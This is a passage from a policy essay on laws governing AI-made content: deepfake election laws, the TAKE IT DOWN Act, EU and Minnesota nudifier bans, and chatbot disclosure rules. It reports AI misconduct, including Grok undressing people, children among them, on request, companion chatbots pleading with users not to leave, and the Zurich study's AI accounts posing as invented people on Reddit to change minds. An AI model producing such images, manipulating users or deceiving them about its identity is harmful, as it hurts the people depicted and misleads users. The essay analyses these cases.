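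(Meta's High Risk label involves a similar prediction, but Meta can live with a vaguer standard than a legislature can, because the First Amendment does not bind private companies.)

The provenance half of the definition caused California little trouble in court because nobody disputed that Kohls had made his video with AI. The law was discriminatory and vague because of the parts meant to keep it narrow by sparing harmless fakes.

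### California's appeal

California did not appeal the ruling on AB 2839. It did appeal the one on AB 2655, to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states (No. 25-6138), and in January 2026 it asked the judges there to reinstate the law. Alliance Defending Freedom quotes its main arguments in order to rebut them:

- AB 2655 doesn't make platforms monitor anything, because they need act only after a user reports a post.
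- A publisher is someone who makes editorial choices. The law leaves platforms no choice about covered content, so it doesn't treat them as publishers.
- On Mendez's reading, Section 230 would override any state law that involves users' content, and states could not stop the spread of dangerous material online.

The opponents answer the first point well, since the law also required platforms to find and remove copies of anything they had already taken down. They call the second illusory because taking away a publisher's choice is how a state would interfere with publishing. The third deserves more weight as a policy concern, but the Ninth Circuit has let some claims over child abuse material and fraudulent advertisements go ahead despite Section 230.

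The opponents replied in March 2026. Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute lists the case as open, with no decision or other step since those replies. Mendez's order protects only X and Rumble, but the state has agreed not to enforce AB 2655 against any online service covered by Section 230. That agreement ends if the Ninth Circuit sets his judgment aside. The free-speech claims against the law, which he never decided, would then revive, so AB 2655 could still be blocked even if California wins the appeal.

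Other states have had similar trouble. A federal court blocked Hawaii's law on election deepfakes in January 2026. Hansen's *Federal judge says AI deepfake election law violates First Amendment* reports that in September, Judge Susan Watters ruled for a political action committee accused of breaking another such law.

### Seventy-eight deepfakes

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, used the record of 2024 to try to find out whether elections needed laws about digital fakes in the first place. For *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they took every case from WIRED magazine's database of known uses of AI in that year's elections around the world and sorted the cases by whether anyone had meant to deceive.

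In 39 of the 78 election deepfakes, nobody had tried to deceive anyone. One Californian candidate who had lost his voice to laryngitis openly used a clone of it to speak to voters, and journalists in Venezuela used AI presenters to avoid government retaliation. A rule that applied to any use of AI would have covered all 39 cases.

For each of the other 39, Kapoor and Narayanan estimated the cost of making something similar without AI, for instance by hiring a video editor or a voice actor. The estimates never exceeded a few hundred dollars. Even WIRED's specialist database got the provenance of one video wrong, listing it as AI-generated when it showed a hired actor.

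The News Literacy Project, an American charity, found cheap fakes seven times as often as AI-made content in misinformation about the 2024 US election. In Bangladesh the ratio was more than twenty to one. One Indian video used jump cuts to remove the word "not", so that the opposition leader Rahul Gandhi seemed to predict his opponent's victory. AB 2839's definition would cover an edit like that. It would probably miss a video from the US campaign that used actors to accuse Harris of a hit-and-run, because the video didn't need any digital alteration.

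With seven cheap fakes for every AI-made one, AI accounted for about an eighth of the two combined. More recent shares from fact-checkers in Europe (about 15%) and Britain (nearly a quarter) are somewhat higher. Those counts cover all kinds of false stories, so the comparison is loose, but they suggest that AI has become more important since 2024 and that most misinformation is still made without it.

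The finding about cost holds up less well today. A few hundred dollars is trivial for a campaign that wants one video, but a lot for a page like the one behind the Haifa fake, which may earn very little from each post, or for someone who wants to smear a local councillor in Scotland. Making a thousand videos by hand at $300 each would cost $300,000. Generators therefore allow new publishers to make fakes and new targets to be faked, even where each individual fake could have been made before.

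Kapoor and Narayanan reply that making misinformation was never the hard part. It still has to reach people, and those most ready to believe it mostly agree with it already. That seems right for a presidential race, which voters already hear a lot about. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that their argument may apply best to close, polarised contests in which the parties already reach most voters.

Their sample is also limited to known cases, so it would miss a fake good enough to go unnoticed, and they acknowledge that the database may have many gaps. A similar list from the German Marshall Fund had 133 entries, though it started earlier. They also sorted cases by intent, so Pablo Xavier's picture of the Pope would have counted as harmless fun, even though people can believe a fake that nobody meant as a deception.

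### The Biden robocall

In the best-known deceptive case, thousands of voters got phone calls two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary in January 2024, in which an AI imitation of Joe Biden's voice urged them to save their vote for November. Steve Kramer, a political consultant, had paid a magician $150 to make the recording. The calls displayed the phone number of a former chair of the state's Democratic Party.

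Mendez cited the call as a real example of the danger that California wanted to prevent. Yet the authorities in New Hampshire and Washington went after it with laws that did not depend on AI:

| Action | What it turned on | How it ended |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fine on Kramer by the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) | False caller identification | $6 million, imposed in September 2024 |
| FCC case against Lingo Telecom, which carried the calls | Failure to verify caller identification properly | $1 million settlement in August 2024 |
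| State prosecution of Kramer | Voter suppression and impersonating a candidate | A jury acquitted him in June 2025 |

The FCC addressed the AI voice separately in February 2024, when it declared that AI-generated voices count as "artificial" under a law that generally requires consent for calls with an artificial or prerecorded voice. That removed doubt about whether the law would cover future calls, such as ones in which an AI talks back. Kramer's call was a recording, so the law would have applied even if he had hired an impressionist.

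The prosecution concerned interference with voting and did not depend on the use of AI, which is close to what Mendez would later recommend. Kramer's lawyer argued that the primary was only a straw poll, because the national party had not approved it, and that the message never named Biden. Kramer said he had wanted to warn people about AI.

The fine was easier to support because the FCC had to show that Kramer had displayed a false number and meant to cause harm, but not that anyone had stayed at home because of the call. This was a provenance offence in the broad sense that engineers use, a lie about where the call came from, and the FCC could prove it with phone records. But after his acquittal, Kramer said he would not pay the fine.

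## Intimate images: laws that cover real and fake alike

California's election law failed partly because nobody could predict what would damage a candidate's prospects. Legislators have an easier task with intimate images published without the subject's consent. The victim is a particular person, and the harm is much the same whether the picture came from a camera, Photoshop or an AI tool. An "AI-generated" label does little to reduce that harm, because a picture can humiliate someone even when viewers know it is fake.

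### Real images and digital forgeries

The US Congress's *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) is about as close to a pure consequence rule as laws on AI content get. The Act, which President Trump signed on May 19, 2025, made it a federal crime to knowingly publish intimate images online without the consent of the person shown. It sets out separate offences for "authentic" images and "digital forgeries". A digital forgery is an intimate image made or altered with AI, other software or any other technological means, and that a reasonable person could not distinguish from a real one. Publishing a forgery made by pasting a face onto a body by hand in an editing program is therefore the same offence as publishing one made with an AI generator.

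| | Authentic image | Digital forgery |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Test that differs, for adults | The publisher knew, or should have known, that the person could reasonably expect privacy when someone made or obtained the image | The person did not consent to publication |
| Other tests, for adults | The person had not exposed the same thing voluntarily in public or commercially; it is not a matter of public concern; publication causes harm or aims to | The same |
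| Test for children | Intent to abuse, humiliate, harass or degrade the child, or to arouse sexual desire | The same |
| Longest sentence for publishing | 2 years (adult), 3 years (child) | The same |
| Longest sentence for threatening to publish | 2 years (adult), 3 years (child) | 18 months (adult), 30 months (child) |

The privacy test makes little sense for a forgery. When someone fakes an intimate image from an ordinary holiday photograph, no private moment has been exposed, so Congress based the test for forgeries on consent to publication.

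The lighter sentences for threats involving digital forgeries are harder to justify. A digital forgery is by definition indistinguishable from a real image, so the victim's family or employer would find it just as convincing. The Act gives no reason for the lighter sentences, though legislators may have thought that a blackmailer with a real secret has more power.

The realism requirement also excludes crude fakes, although classmates may share them just as eagerly. A publisher might even argue that a visible "AI-generated" stamp makes an image distinguishable from a real one. If that argument succeeded, a provenance label would weaken the victim's protection.

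Whether a victim can claim damages may also depend on whether the image is real or fake. NAAG, the association of state attorneys general, notes that the Act gives victims no express right to sue. A 2022 federal law lets victims sue over unaltered images, but courts have not settled whether it covers forgeries. Because Congress wrote separate offences for real and forged images in 2025, a court might infer that the older law covers only real ones. The victim's lawyer could answer that the Act defines a forgery as a kind of intimate image.

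### The 48-hour rule

Since May 19, 2026, the Act's second part has required platforms to remove an intimate image within 48 hours of a valid request and make reasonable efforts to find and remove known identical copies. The person shown, or someone authorised to act for them, has to sign the request, say where the image is, give contact details and state a good-faith belief that it was posted without consent.

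Nobody has to determine whether AI made the picture, so a platform doesn't need a detector or an intact watermark. A reviewer can usually see whether a picture is intimate, but not whether the person in it agreed to its publication, so the Act relies on the requester's word.

Unlike California's AB 2655, the duty has no minimum platform size. It covers public services that mainly host users' content and services that regularly publish non-consensual intimate images. Email and broadband providers are exempt. Section 230, which preempted AB 2655, is less of an obstacle because it is a federal law and Congress can make exceptions to it.

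### The first months of enforcement

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, enforces the removal duty. Shortly before the deadline, it sent reminders to companies including Amazon, Apple, Meta, Microsoft, TikTok and X, according to the ABA Journal's *FTC warns companies to comply with Take It Down Act*. When enforcement began, the FTC (2026) opened a website for complaints about platforms that ignore requests or have no way to receive them.

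The FTC then wrote to 12 "nudify" websites, which use AI to undress people in photographs. JURIST's *US Federal Trade Commission warns 12 ‘nudify’ websites to comply* (2026) gives the possible penalty as $53,088 per violation. The FTC criticised the sites for having no removal process, but said its letter was not a formal finding that they had broken the law. A removal process is an odd remedy for such a site, because the victim usually doesn't know that a stranger has made a picture of her there, and the stranger can download it before she finds out.

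In September the FTC was still collecting evidence from the public. Its *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) asked people to report any platform that had not acted after 48 hours.

Wrongful takedowns are harder to trace. The Act doesn't require platforms to publish how many requests they receive, grant or refuse, or to tell the person whose post they removed. Without such figures, outsiders can't calculate an error rate, which was also the problem with Meta's AI labels.

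### Late, open to abuse and too quick to delete

Critics object that takedowns come only after the damage is done, and that victims have to find the images themselves. Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted and Ignored*, make this complaint about European law, which has no fixed removal deadline. They searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament and found 50, 46 of them women, "depicted in or associated with" deepfake pornography. That wording is broad, and only eight of the 50, all women, had manipulated images live on a site. Twenty-two appeared on pages with a link to a nudify tool beside their biography or portrait. Few of those women can have known about the pages, and they can't request removal until they do.

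A removal deadline still limits how far an image spreads, and the criminal offence may deter some people from posting one. The duty to remove copies helps less than it seems to, because it covers only known identical copies. Adding a caption may be enough to prevent a match, as may have happened with the Haifa video.

The complaint system is also easy to abuse. *A Takedown of the Take It Down Act* (2025), on Eric Goldman's blog, warns that the removal duty may cover more content than the criminal offences do. The offences exclude matters of public concern, for instance, but the removal section does not. A politician could therefore demand the removal of a genuine, newsworthy picture that is legal to publish. Unlike US copyright law, which has a similar takedown system, the TAKE IT DOWN Act neither lets uploaders contest a removal nor makes people liable for knowingly false claims.

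The short deadline makes this worse. At the maximum penalty, refusing a request with a 1% chance of being valid has an expected cost of about $530. Removing the post carries almost no legal risk, because the Act protects platforms that remove material in good faith, even if it turns out to be lawful.

Two details of the text reduce this problem. A platform breaks the rule only if it fails to "reasonably comply", so the FTC is unlikely to punish an honest mistake about a doubtful request. The protection applies only when the facts make unlawful publication apparent, so a platform that deletes a news article without looking at it might not qualify.

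Barrington (2025), in *Generative AI is Neither Too Unprecedented Nor Too New to Regulate*, accepts that the Act is overbroad and could be misused. She still supports its approach because it treats real and AI-made images as equally harmful, and she thinks people should be able to have synthetic images of themselves removed. That seems right for intimate images, where leaving a violation up usually does far more damage than removing a lawful picture by mistake. This supports fast removal, but it doesn't justify denying the uploader an appeal afterwards.

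### Grok and the source of the images

Around the turn of 2026, users of X found that Grok, the platform's built-in chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, would undress people in photographs on request. According to Techdirt, a technology blog, it put people, including children, in bikinis or stripped them in other ways. Musk joined in by asking for a bikini picture with his own face on it. When the press pointed out that some pictures showed children, he said that people who used Grok in this way would "suffer consequences".

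Police arrested several people for using Grok to make child abuse material, in some cases after X reported them. xAI has sued users who it says evaded Grok's safeguards, and people shown in such images have sued xAI.

The TAKE IT DOWN Act did not cover many of the pictures. Its definition of an intimate image, borrowed from the 2022 law, includes exposed intimate parts and sexually explicit conduct, but not swimwear. A woman whose photograph Grok had altered to show her in a bikini could be humiliated in front of thousands of people and have no right to have the image removed within 48 hours.

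Regulators moved quickly, mostly with laws they already had. Just Security's *Grok, Deepfakes, and the Collapse of the Content/Capability Distinction* describes a criminal inquiry in France, action by Britain's regulator under the Online Safety Act, and pressure on X from Australia, Brazil, Canada, India and Japan. It says they were fast because only the method of production was new. Regulators already accepted that child abuse material is harmful and that intimate images require consent.

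The article's main argument, however, is that rules about content are not enough. Takedowns, labels and penalties for users all come after a tool has made the image, and they don't stop it from making more. The work of enforcing these rules therefore grows with the number of harmful images.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a tool makes 10,000 abusive images a day. Victims find and report 5% of them, and platforms remove every reported image on time. The other 9,500 stay up. If output doubles, platforms must process twice as many requests, and 19,000 images stay up. A filter inside the tool that refuses 95% of attempts would leave 500 of the original 10,000 images, before any victim had to report one.

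The company that runs the tool can also recognise the abuse more easily than a moderator can. A moderator who sees only the finished picture can't tell whether the person in it consented. The company has the original photograph and the instruction to remove the clothes, which together are strong evidence of what the user wants.

But a filter works only in tools whose makers install it. If half of the 10,000 images come from offshore sites or from open-weight models on people's own computers, the total falls to 5,250 instead of 500, and victims would still need the right to have images taken down.

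X itself responded by blocking certain prompts in some countries. Just Security calls this inadequate because users can disguise their location and a picture of a British woman harms her wherever someone made it. It would prefer X to apply the limits worldwide.

### Europe bans the tools

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) put a rule about tools into law. Since December 2, 2026, it has been illegal to put on the EU market an AI system that makes realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activity, without their explicit consent. A parallel ban covers child sexual abuse material. Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, quotes the provisions. A provider breaks them in either of two situations:

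- The system's purpose is to make such material.
- The system was not meant for it, but people can foreseeably and repeatedly get such material out of it without significant technical changes, and the provider lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards.

The second condition covers general-purpose tools like Grok. A provider can break the law before anyone publishes a picture, because the offence is offering an unsafe system. Marking the output as AI-made, as Article 50 requires, is not a defence.

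This is a mixed rule, so someone who makes the same picture by hand in an editing program falls under ordinary criminal law instead. The ban on *using* such systems is even narrower, because it applies only to deployers who set out to make the forbidden material. Private individuals are generally not deployers, so a pupil who uses an app to make fake nudes of classmates probably doesn't break this rule, though the app's provider does and the pupil may be guilty of another offence.

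The recitals, which explain the law's purpose, suggest safeguards such as cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering prompts and outputs, and acting on reports of misuse. The provider of a tool for making intimate images of consenting people must have a reliable way to collect and demonstrate their consent. The ban doesn't cover cartoons, pictures of people nobody could identify, or partial nudity that reveals no intimate parts. It would also allow many of Grok's bikini pictures.

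The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, more than twice the maximum for failing to mark AI output. Enforcement has barely begun. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reports that nine of the ten most popular nudify sites were still accessible on the first day of the ban. The tenth, which was subject to Estonian law, seemed to have gone. The ten sites drew more than 38 million visits in October, over six million of them from the EU. The European Commission has asked Apple, Google and Meta what they are doing to stop such tools spreading.

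A site can legally stay online if it has added adequate safeguards. Mantzarlis (2026) says in *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* that outsiders can't verify the sites' safeguards. Rules about tools generally have this weakness. Anyone can check whether a particular picture has come down, but to judge a safeguard, a regulator has to test the system or get information from the company.

Shultz and colleagues want the ban to cover the misuse of open-weight models and the gateway pages that advertise nudify tools. They would also require app stores, payment companies, web hosts and domain registrars to check whom they serve. These firms are easier to reach than an anonymous site owner abroad, but they would have to judge which customers run illegal tools.

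EDRi, a network of digital-rights groups, complains in its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) that legislators rushed the bans through when the AI Act already had a procedure for reviewing its prohibitions. The Commission is still consulting on guidelines until January 8, 2027, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026). Companies therefore have to comply before they know how regulators will interpret "reasonable and adequate".

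### Minnesota's stricter version

Minnesota also banned nudification tools, effective August 1, 2026. Website operators and software developers may not let users turn a photograph of an identifiable person into a realistic image of an intimate body part that the original did not show (MPR News, *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit*, 2026). Kosseff, in *Musk’s Minnesota Deepfake Fight Could Define AI’s First Amendment* (2026), describes this as strict liability, and the state can seek up to $500,000 for each violation.

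The difference from the EU's rule matters most for companies that try to prevent abuse. xAI says its image tool now has "rigorous protections". In Europe, adequate protections would be a defence for a general-purpose tool. Under strict liability, a filter that stopped 99.99% of a million attempts would still let 100 through, which could cost the company up to $50 million. That gives a company a strong reason to improve its filter, but also a reason to refuse lawful edits or stop offering image editing in the state.

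xAI sued days before the law took effect, arguing that it violates the First Amendment. The US Justice Department supported the company, as Constantin (2026) reports in *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*. So, more reluctantly, did Masnick, who wrote for Techdirt that nudify apps deserve shunning but that the law is badly drafted and far too broad. A district judge refused to suspend it in September, mainly because xAI had waited nearly three months to sue and had not shown irreparable harm. On October 2 a federal appeals court suspended it during xAI's appeal, in what Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026) describes as a one-sentence order without reasons. The courts have therefore not yet said whether a state may punish the maker of a tool in this way.

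### Images of children who do not exist

How someone made a sexual image of a child can be part of the harm. In *New York v. Ferber* (1982), the US Supreme Court let states ban such images of real children even when they are not legally obscene, largely because making them involves abusing a child. Congress extended the ban in 1996 to images that only appeared to show a minor, including computer-generated ones. In *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), the Court struck down the extension, reasoning that an image made without a child records no crime and making it creates no victim.

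The government had argued from consequences. It said that virtual images could encourage abusers, that abusers could use them to groom children, and that realistic fakes would make it harder to prosecute people over real images. The Court found the link to actual abuse too indirect. On the last point, it held that the state may not ban lawful speech to suppress unlawful speech. Justice Clarence Thomas agreed with the result, noting that the government could point to no defendant who had escaped conviction by claiming that real images were computer-generated. But he wrote that the answer might be different if technology ever made it impossible to prosecute people over real images.

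The ruling left two kinds of artificial image open to prosecution. The first is obscene material, which has no First Amendment protection regardless of who or what made it. The second is altered pictures of real, identifiable children, which fall under a separate ban that nobody in the case had challenged. Federal appeals courts have since generally upheld that ban because the pictures show a real child, even if the scene is fake. Many pictures from nudify tools fall into this second category.

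Congress responded in 2003 with a narrower ban on computer-generated images indistinguishable from those of a real minor. It also created an offence for obscene depictions of minors that applies even if the child depicted does not exist. The TAKE IT DOWN Act's criminal offences exclude material covered by those older laws, which carry heavier penalties.

In 2025, a judge in Wisconsin issued an early ruling on AI-made material in the case of Steven Anderegg, whom the government accused of making obscene images of children with the generator Stable Diffusion. The judge let the charges of producing and distributing the images go ahead but dismissed the charge of possessing them, relying on a 1969 Supreme Court decision that protects the private possession of obscene material at home. That protection doesn't extend to images of real abused children, so the origin of an image can decide whether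 possessing it is a crime. The government appealed the dismissal.

European legislators accepted an argument close to the one the Supreme Court rejected. The EU's new ban treats wholly synthetic child abuse material as a grave threat because it may normalise and perpetuate violence against children. The ban makes exceptions for police work and for testing whether a system complies.

Image generators have weakened the factual basis of the 2002 ruling. In 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory found known abuse images in LAION-5B, a public dataset that developers had used to train image generators, so even a picture of a fictional child may depend on the abuse of real children. Fakes are also now good enough to raise the problem that Thomas described. Investigators who can't tell real images from synthetic ones may spend weeks looking for a child who was never in danger, which delays the search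 for real victims. A reliable watermark would be more useful here than almost anywhere else, but investigators still couldn't safely set aside a marked image, because an abuser could forge the mark on a real photograph.

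## Laws that make a chatbot say it is a machine

Someone chatting with a stranger online may want to know whether the stranger is a person or a machine, just as an investigator may need to know whether the child in a suspicious picture is real. Laws in California and the EU require companies to disclose that a chatbot is a machine, but they differ on when companies must do so.

| | California's bot law (2018) | EU AI Act, Article 50(1) | California's SB 243 (2025) |
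| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| In force since | July 2019 | August 2, 2026 | January 1, 2026 |
| Who has the duty | Anyone who uses a bot to deal with people in California online | Providers of AI systems that deal directly with people | Operators of companion chatbots |
| What triggers disclosure | Intent to deceive, for a sale or a vote | Any direct interaction, unless the AI is obvious | A reasonable person would take the chatbot for a human, or the operator knows the user is a minor |
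| Ordinary customer service bots | Only if they deceive | Covered | Excluded |
| Who can act on a breach | Public authorities | Public authorities, including after a complaint | Anyone the breach has injured |

### Deception, contact and companionship

The bot law, California Legislature's *SB 1001* (2018), is a mixed rule. It applies only if the bot's user intends to mislead someone about its artificial identity, in order to deceive that person about the content of the message and to promote a sale or influence a vote. The law probably doesn't cover a sales bot that calls itself Jenny but describes its product accurately, or a bot that only wastes people's time. Schwartz (2019), a lawyer writing soon after the law passed, pointed out that these limits leave bots that provide public services largely unaffected.

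Article 50(1) is much closer to a pure provenance rule. In Europe, Jenny would have to introduce herself as an AI at the start, however honest the rest of her pitch. The exception for obvious cases is narrow. The European Commission says in its non-binding July guidelines that an average member of the likely audience must have almost no doubt that they are dealing with an AI. Knowing that chatbots exist isn't enough. A coding assistant sold only to professional developers qualifies, as does a character in a single-player video game, but a lifelike robot pet does not.

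The guidelines also rule out some cheap ways to comply. A line in the terms and conditions is insufficient, and so is calling the chatbot an "assistant". A system must disclose what it is when someone asks. An AI agent that makes bookings or negotiates contracts must also tell people on whose behalf it is acting. (Whether agents should identify themselves to websites is a separate dispute.)

Police may use undercover AI agents without disclosure if the law authorises it, but an AI hotline where the public reports crimes must disclose that it is AI. Customer service staff who use AI to draft replies are also exempt if they properly review the text and send it themselves. As with published text, the law does not require disclosure of AI origin once a person has taken over.

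SB 243 covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over time. *Adam's Law*, by two lawyers (Eichen and Leong, 2026), notes that this definition probably includes some general-purpose chatbots as well as apps sold as companions. But the definition leaves out bots used only for customer service. People are more likely to mistake one of those for a human than they are a companion they chose from an app store.

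### Two approaches in one statute

California Legislature's *SB 243* (2025) puts a provenance duty and a set of harm duties side by side, and neither depends on the other.

Under the provenance duty, the operator must clearly notify users that the chatbot is not human if a reasonable person would otherwise be misled. The operator must notify users it knows to be minors regardless. During a continuing conversation, it must also remind these minors at least every three hours that the chatbot is artificial and that they should take a break.

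An operator may not let its chatbot talk to anyone unless it has a protocol to prevent content about suicide and self-harm. The protocol must refer users who express thoughts of suicide or self-harm to a crisis service, and the operator must publish the protocol's details. If the operator knows a user is a minor, it must also take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from producing sexually explicit pictures or telling the minor to engage in sexual conduct.

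This arrangement avoids a problem that caused California's election law to fail, which was that speakers had to predict harm before they could know whether the law applied to them. An operator can issue the notice without predicting anything, and must have the suicide protocol even if every user knows the chatbot is software. But the harm duty mostly concerns procedure, so an operator with a sound protocol that fails in a particular case may still have complied.

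A frequent user can also easily miss the three-hour reminder. A 15-year-old who talks to a chatbot for 50 minutes every evening spends nearly six hours a week with it, but she never gets the reminder if each evening counts as a new conversation.

### What disclosure cost in 2019

Two experiments from 2019 show why a company might prefer not to say that its chatbot is a machine. Both predate modern chatbots, so their numbers are dated, but they remain useful because the researchers could vary what people knew.

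In *Machines vs. Humans*, Luo, Tong, Fang and Qu randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers of a financial company in Asia to receive loan offers by telephone from experienced staff, inexperienced staff or a voice chatbot. Some customers in the chatbot group learned at the start that the caller was a machine, some learned later, and some were never told. When customers were not told, the chatbot sold as well as the experienced staff and about four times as well as the inexperienced staff. Disclosure at the start cut the chatbot's sales by almost 80%.

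Customers who knew they were talking to a chatbot cut the call short and thought it less knowledgeable and less empathetic, although it followed the same kind of script. The effect was smaller when disclosure came later in the call, but late disclosure is unlawful in Europe, where the notice must come no later than the first interaction. The effect was also smaller among customers who already had experience with AI. Far more people have that experience now, so the effect may well be smaller today.

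A fall in sales does not necessarily hurt customers, since some may have been better off without the loan. This objection is harder to make against the other experiment. In *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation*, Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues had almost 700 people play a repeated prisoner's dilemma online. In each round, both players choose whether to cooperate. Each earns more by refusing, whatever the other does, but they earn more together if both cooperate.

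Participants played with a human or a bot, and the researchers told them either the truth about their partner or the opposite. This gave four groups:

| | Told "human" | Told "bot" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Partner was a human | True | False |
| Partner was a bot | False | True |

In a repeated game, bots that people took for humans got more cooperation than humans did. That advantage disappeared when people knew they were playing with a bot, and it did not return even after the bot had cooperated for many rounds. Both sides earned less when people knew, so an overseer who looked only at consequences would have told the bot to claim to be human.

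### Reminders and emotional reliance

The case for reminders is different with companion chatbots, where the worry is that people will grow too attached. UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots could be harmful, researchers say* summarises a February 2026 opinion paper by Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo, who doubt that reminders will help. They argue that people in relationships with chatbots already know they are talking to a machine and get attached anyway. Many confide in a chatbot because it isn't human and so won't judge them or gossip, and confiding deepens the attachment.

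They also think a reminder could hurt. Someone who feels supported only by a chatbot may feel lonelier when told again that it is a machine. In the most extreme case, they fear that the thought of a companion being unreachable in this world could contribute to suicidal thinking, and they cite a young person whose last message expressed a wish to join the chatbot. One message can't show that a reminder would have made things worse. They want research on the wording and timing of reminders rather than an end to all of them.

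Other work supports their first point. Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026), in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, studied how teenagers rely on companion chatbots and found that knowing the companion was artificial did not prevent guilt, a sense of obligation, grief or distress. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), participants, who knew they were talking to an AI, chatted for 15 minutes and then tried to leave. In some groups the chatbot answered with lines such as "Please don't leave, I need you!" These replies kept people talking for longer, out of curiosity or annoyance more than enjoyment.

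*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a longer trial, which followed 981 ChatGPT users for four weeks and more than 300,000 messages. The trial varied whether people typed or spoke to the chatbot, and whether the conversations were personal. Neither made a significant difference to loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence or problematic use. People who chose to use the chatbot more did worse on all of these, whichever group they were in, though loneliness may have caused the heavy use rather than resulted from it. If heavy use causes the harm, a limit on session length is a more direct remedy than a notice that the chatbot is a machine.

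UBC News' *Are you addicted to your AI chatbot?* (2026) reports on a study by University of British Columbia researchers who are more hopeful about reminders. They think reminders inside the chat could help, partly because some users don't know that chatbots aren't real. A notice could correct that belief, but most of the people whom Laestadius and Campos-Castillo describe already know this, so they learn nothing new from it. Even in the Canadian study, building relationships with real people helped emotionally attached users most.

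The claim that people confide more in a machine is less certain. *Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human* (Dolan, 2025) describes an experiment in which participants revealed more to a chatbot, and felt better supported, when they believed it was a person. But they had not sought out a machine to talk to, and people who do may respond differently.

None of these studies ran the obvious test, which is to give reminders to some users and not others for weeks. California and New York therefore required reminders without good evidence that they reduce reliance.

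### The Reddit experiment

From late 2024 to early 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich ran an experiment on Change My View, a Reddit forum with almost four million members, where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. AI accounts posted more than 1,700 comments without disclosing that they were AI. Some invented identities to support their arguments, including a male survivor of statutory rape, a trauma counsellor, and a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. For some comments, a second model first guessed the original poster's age, sex, ethnicity, location and politics from their earlier posts, to tailor the argument to them.

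The researchers reported in their draft that the AI comments changed people's minds three to six times as often as human ones. When the forum's moderators disclosed the experiment in April 2025, members were furious. The university gave the lead researcher a warning, and the team decided not to publish.

People who object to the experiment could be objecting to the hidden AI, to its effects or to the lack of consent. Changing one feature at a time helps separate these objections.

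If the comments had carried an AI label, the invented survivor would have made no sense, but the other arguments might have persuaded just as well, as labelled policy messages did in the experiment by Gallegos and colleagues. The researchers would still have profiled people and tried to change their views without asking them. If students had written every comment by hand, with the same false biographies and profiling, most members would surely still have been angry. If the comments had changed nobody's mind, that would hardly have excused the researchers.

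Consent makes a larger difference. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues also lied to people about whether they were dealing with a bot, but those people had signed up for an experiment, and nobody was outraged. The main wrong in the Zurich study was therefore using false personal stories to experiment on people who had not agreed to it. The hidden AI made this worse because its use broke the forum's rule against undisclosed AI and let a small team tell far more false stories than they could have written themselves.

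The researchers replied that disclosure would have made the study impossible and that they had read each comment before posting it. The moderators pointed out that OpenAI had studied persuasion using the forum's old posts, without experimenting on its members.

None of the three disclosure laws clearly covers this case. California's bot law would not apply because the comments didn't promote a sale or a vote, nor would the companion chatbot law, because the accounts were not companions. Article 50(1) covers AI bots on social media, but it was not yet in force. Even if it had been, the researchers could have argued that humans had reviewed and sent every comment, or that the Act's exclusion for research applied. A regulator might well have rejected the first argument, since the Commission warns against using human review to get around the duty.

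### A right to know

Defenders of disclosure often point to its effects. The reason given in the Act is that people who know they are dealing with an AI can decide how far to trust it. But many also think people have a right to know, even if not knowing would do them no harm.

Suppose a widower exchanges messages every day for a year with someone he believes to be a retired teacher. The messages cheer him up, cost him nothing and contain no bad advice. The teacher is actually a company's chatbot, but he never finds out. Someone checking for harm would find that he is happier. But all year he wrongly believed that somebody was glad to hear from him. If he would have minded, it is natural to say that the company wronged him. People who believe that only experiences matter to a person's welfare will disagree, but even they may worry about how such cases will affect other people's friendships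 once they are common.

*How digital medicine redefines the landscape of care* makes a version of this argument about therapy. It argues that however well a machine imitates the signs of care, it cannot care about a patient, as a human therapist can, so the patient is not getting what he thinks he is. Any tool that simulates empathy should therefore disclose that it is a machine. The argument depends on machines being unable to care, which not everyone accepts, but a patient could reasonably want to know even if that question is open.

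A less contentious reason for these laws is that people can't choose between a person and a machine unless they know which is which. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) suggests why that choice might matter. Participants recalled an emotional experience and said whether they would rather discuss it with an AI chatbot or a human. They then had a five-minute discussion, some with the listener they had picked and others with the opposite one. The AI gave better support only to people who had chosen it. Dolan's experiment suggests another reason. If people reveal more when they think they are talking to a human, a company that hides its chatbot collects secrets they would have kept from a machine.

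Because people have a right to know, the sales lost to disclosure in the 2019 experiments also don't settle whether the law should require it. A customer may refuse to buy from a competent chatbot out of prejudice, but people are allowed to be prejudiced about whom they talk to on the phone. A right like this can still be outweighed when enough is at stake. For example, few people would want a crisis line to lose callers over a long announcement, and a short one would respect the right just as well.

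### When a notice replaces protection

The usual objection to disclosure laws is that requiring a notice costs companies little and is easy to pass, so it can replace rules that would protect people. The 2018 law comes close to allowing this. California's *Business and Professions Code section 17941* exempts anyone who clearly discloses a bot from liability under that section, even if the bot then makes false claims about what it is selling. Ordinary fraud law still applies to those claims. The later laws are more explicit that other duties remain. SB 243 states that its duties add to any others, and the Commission says that complying with Article 50 doesn't make a system lawful.

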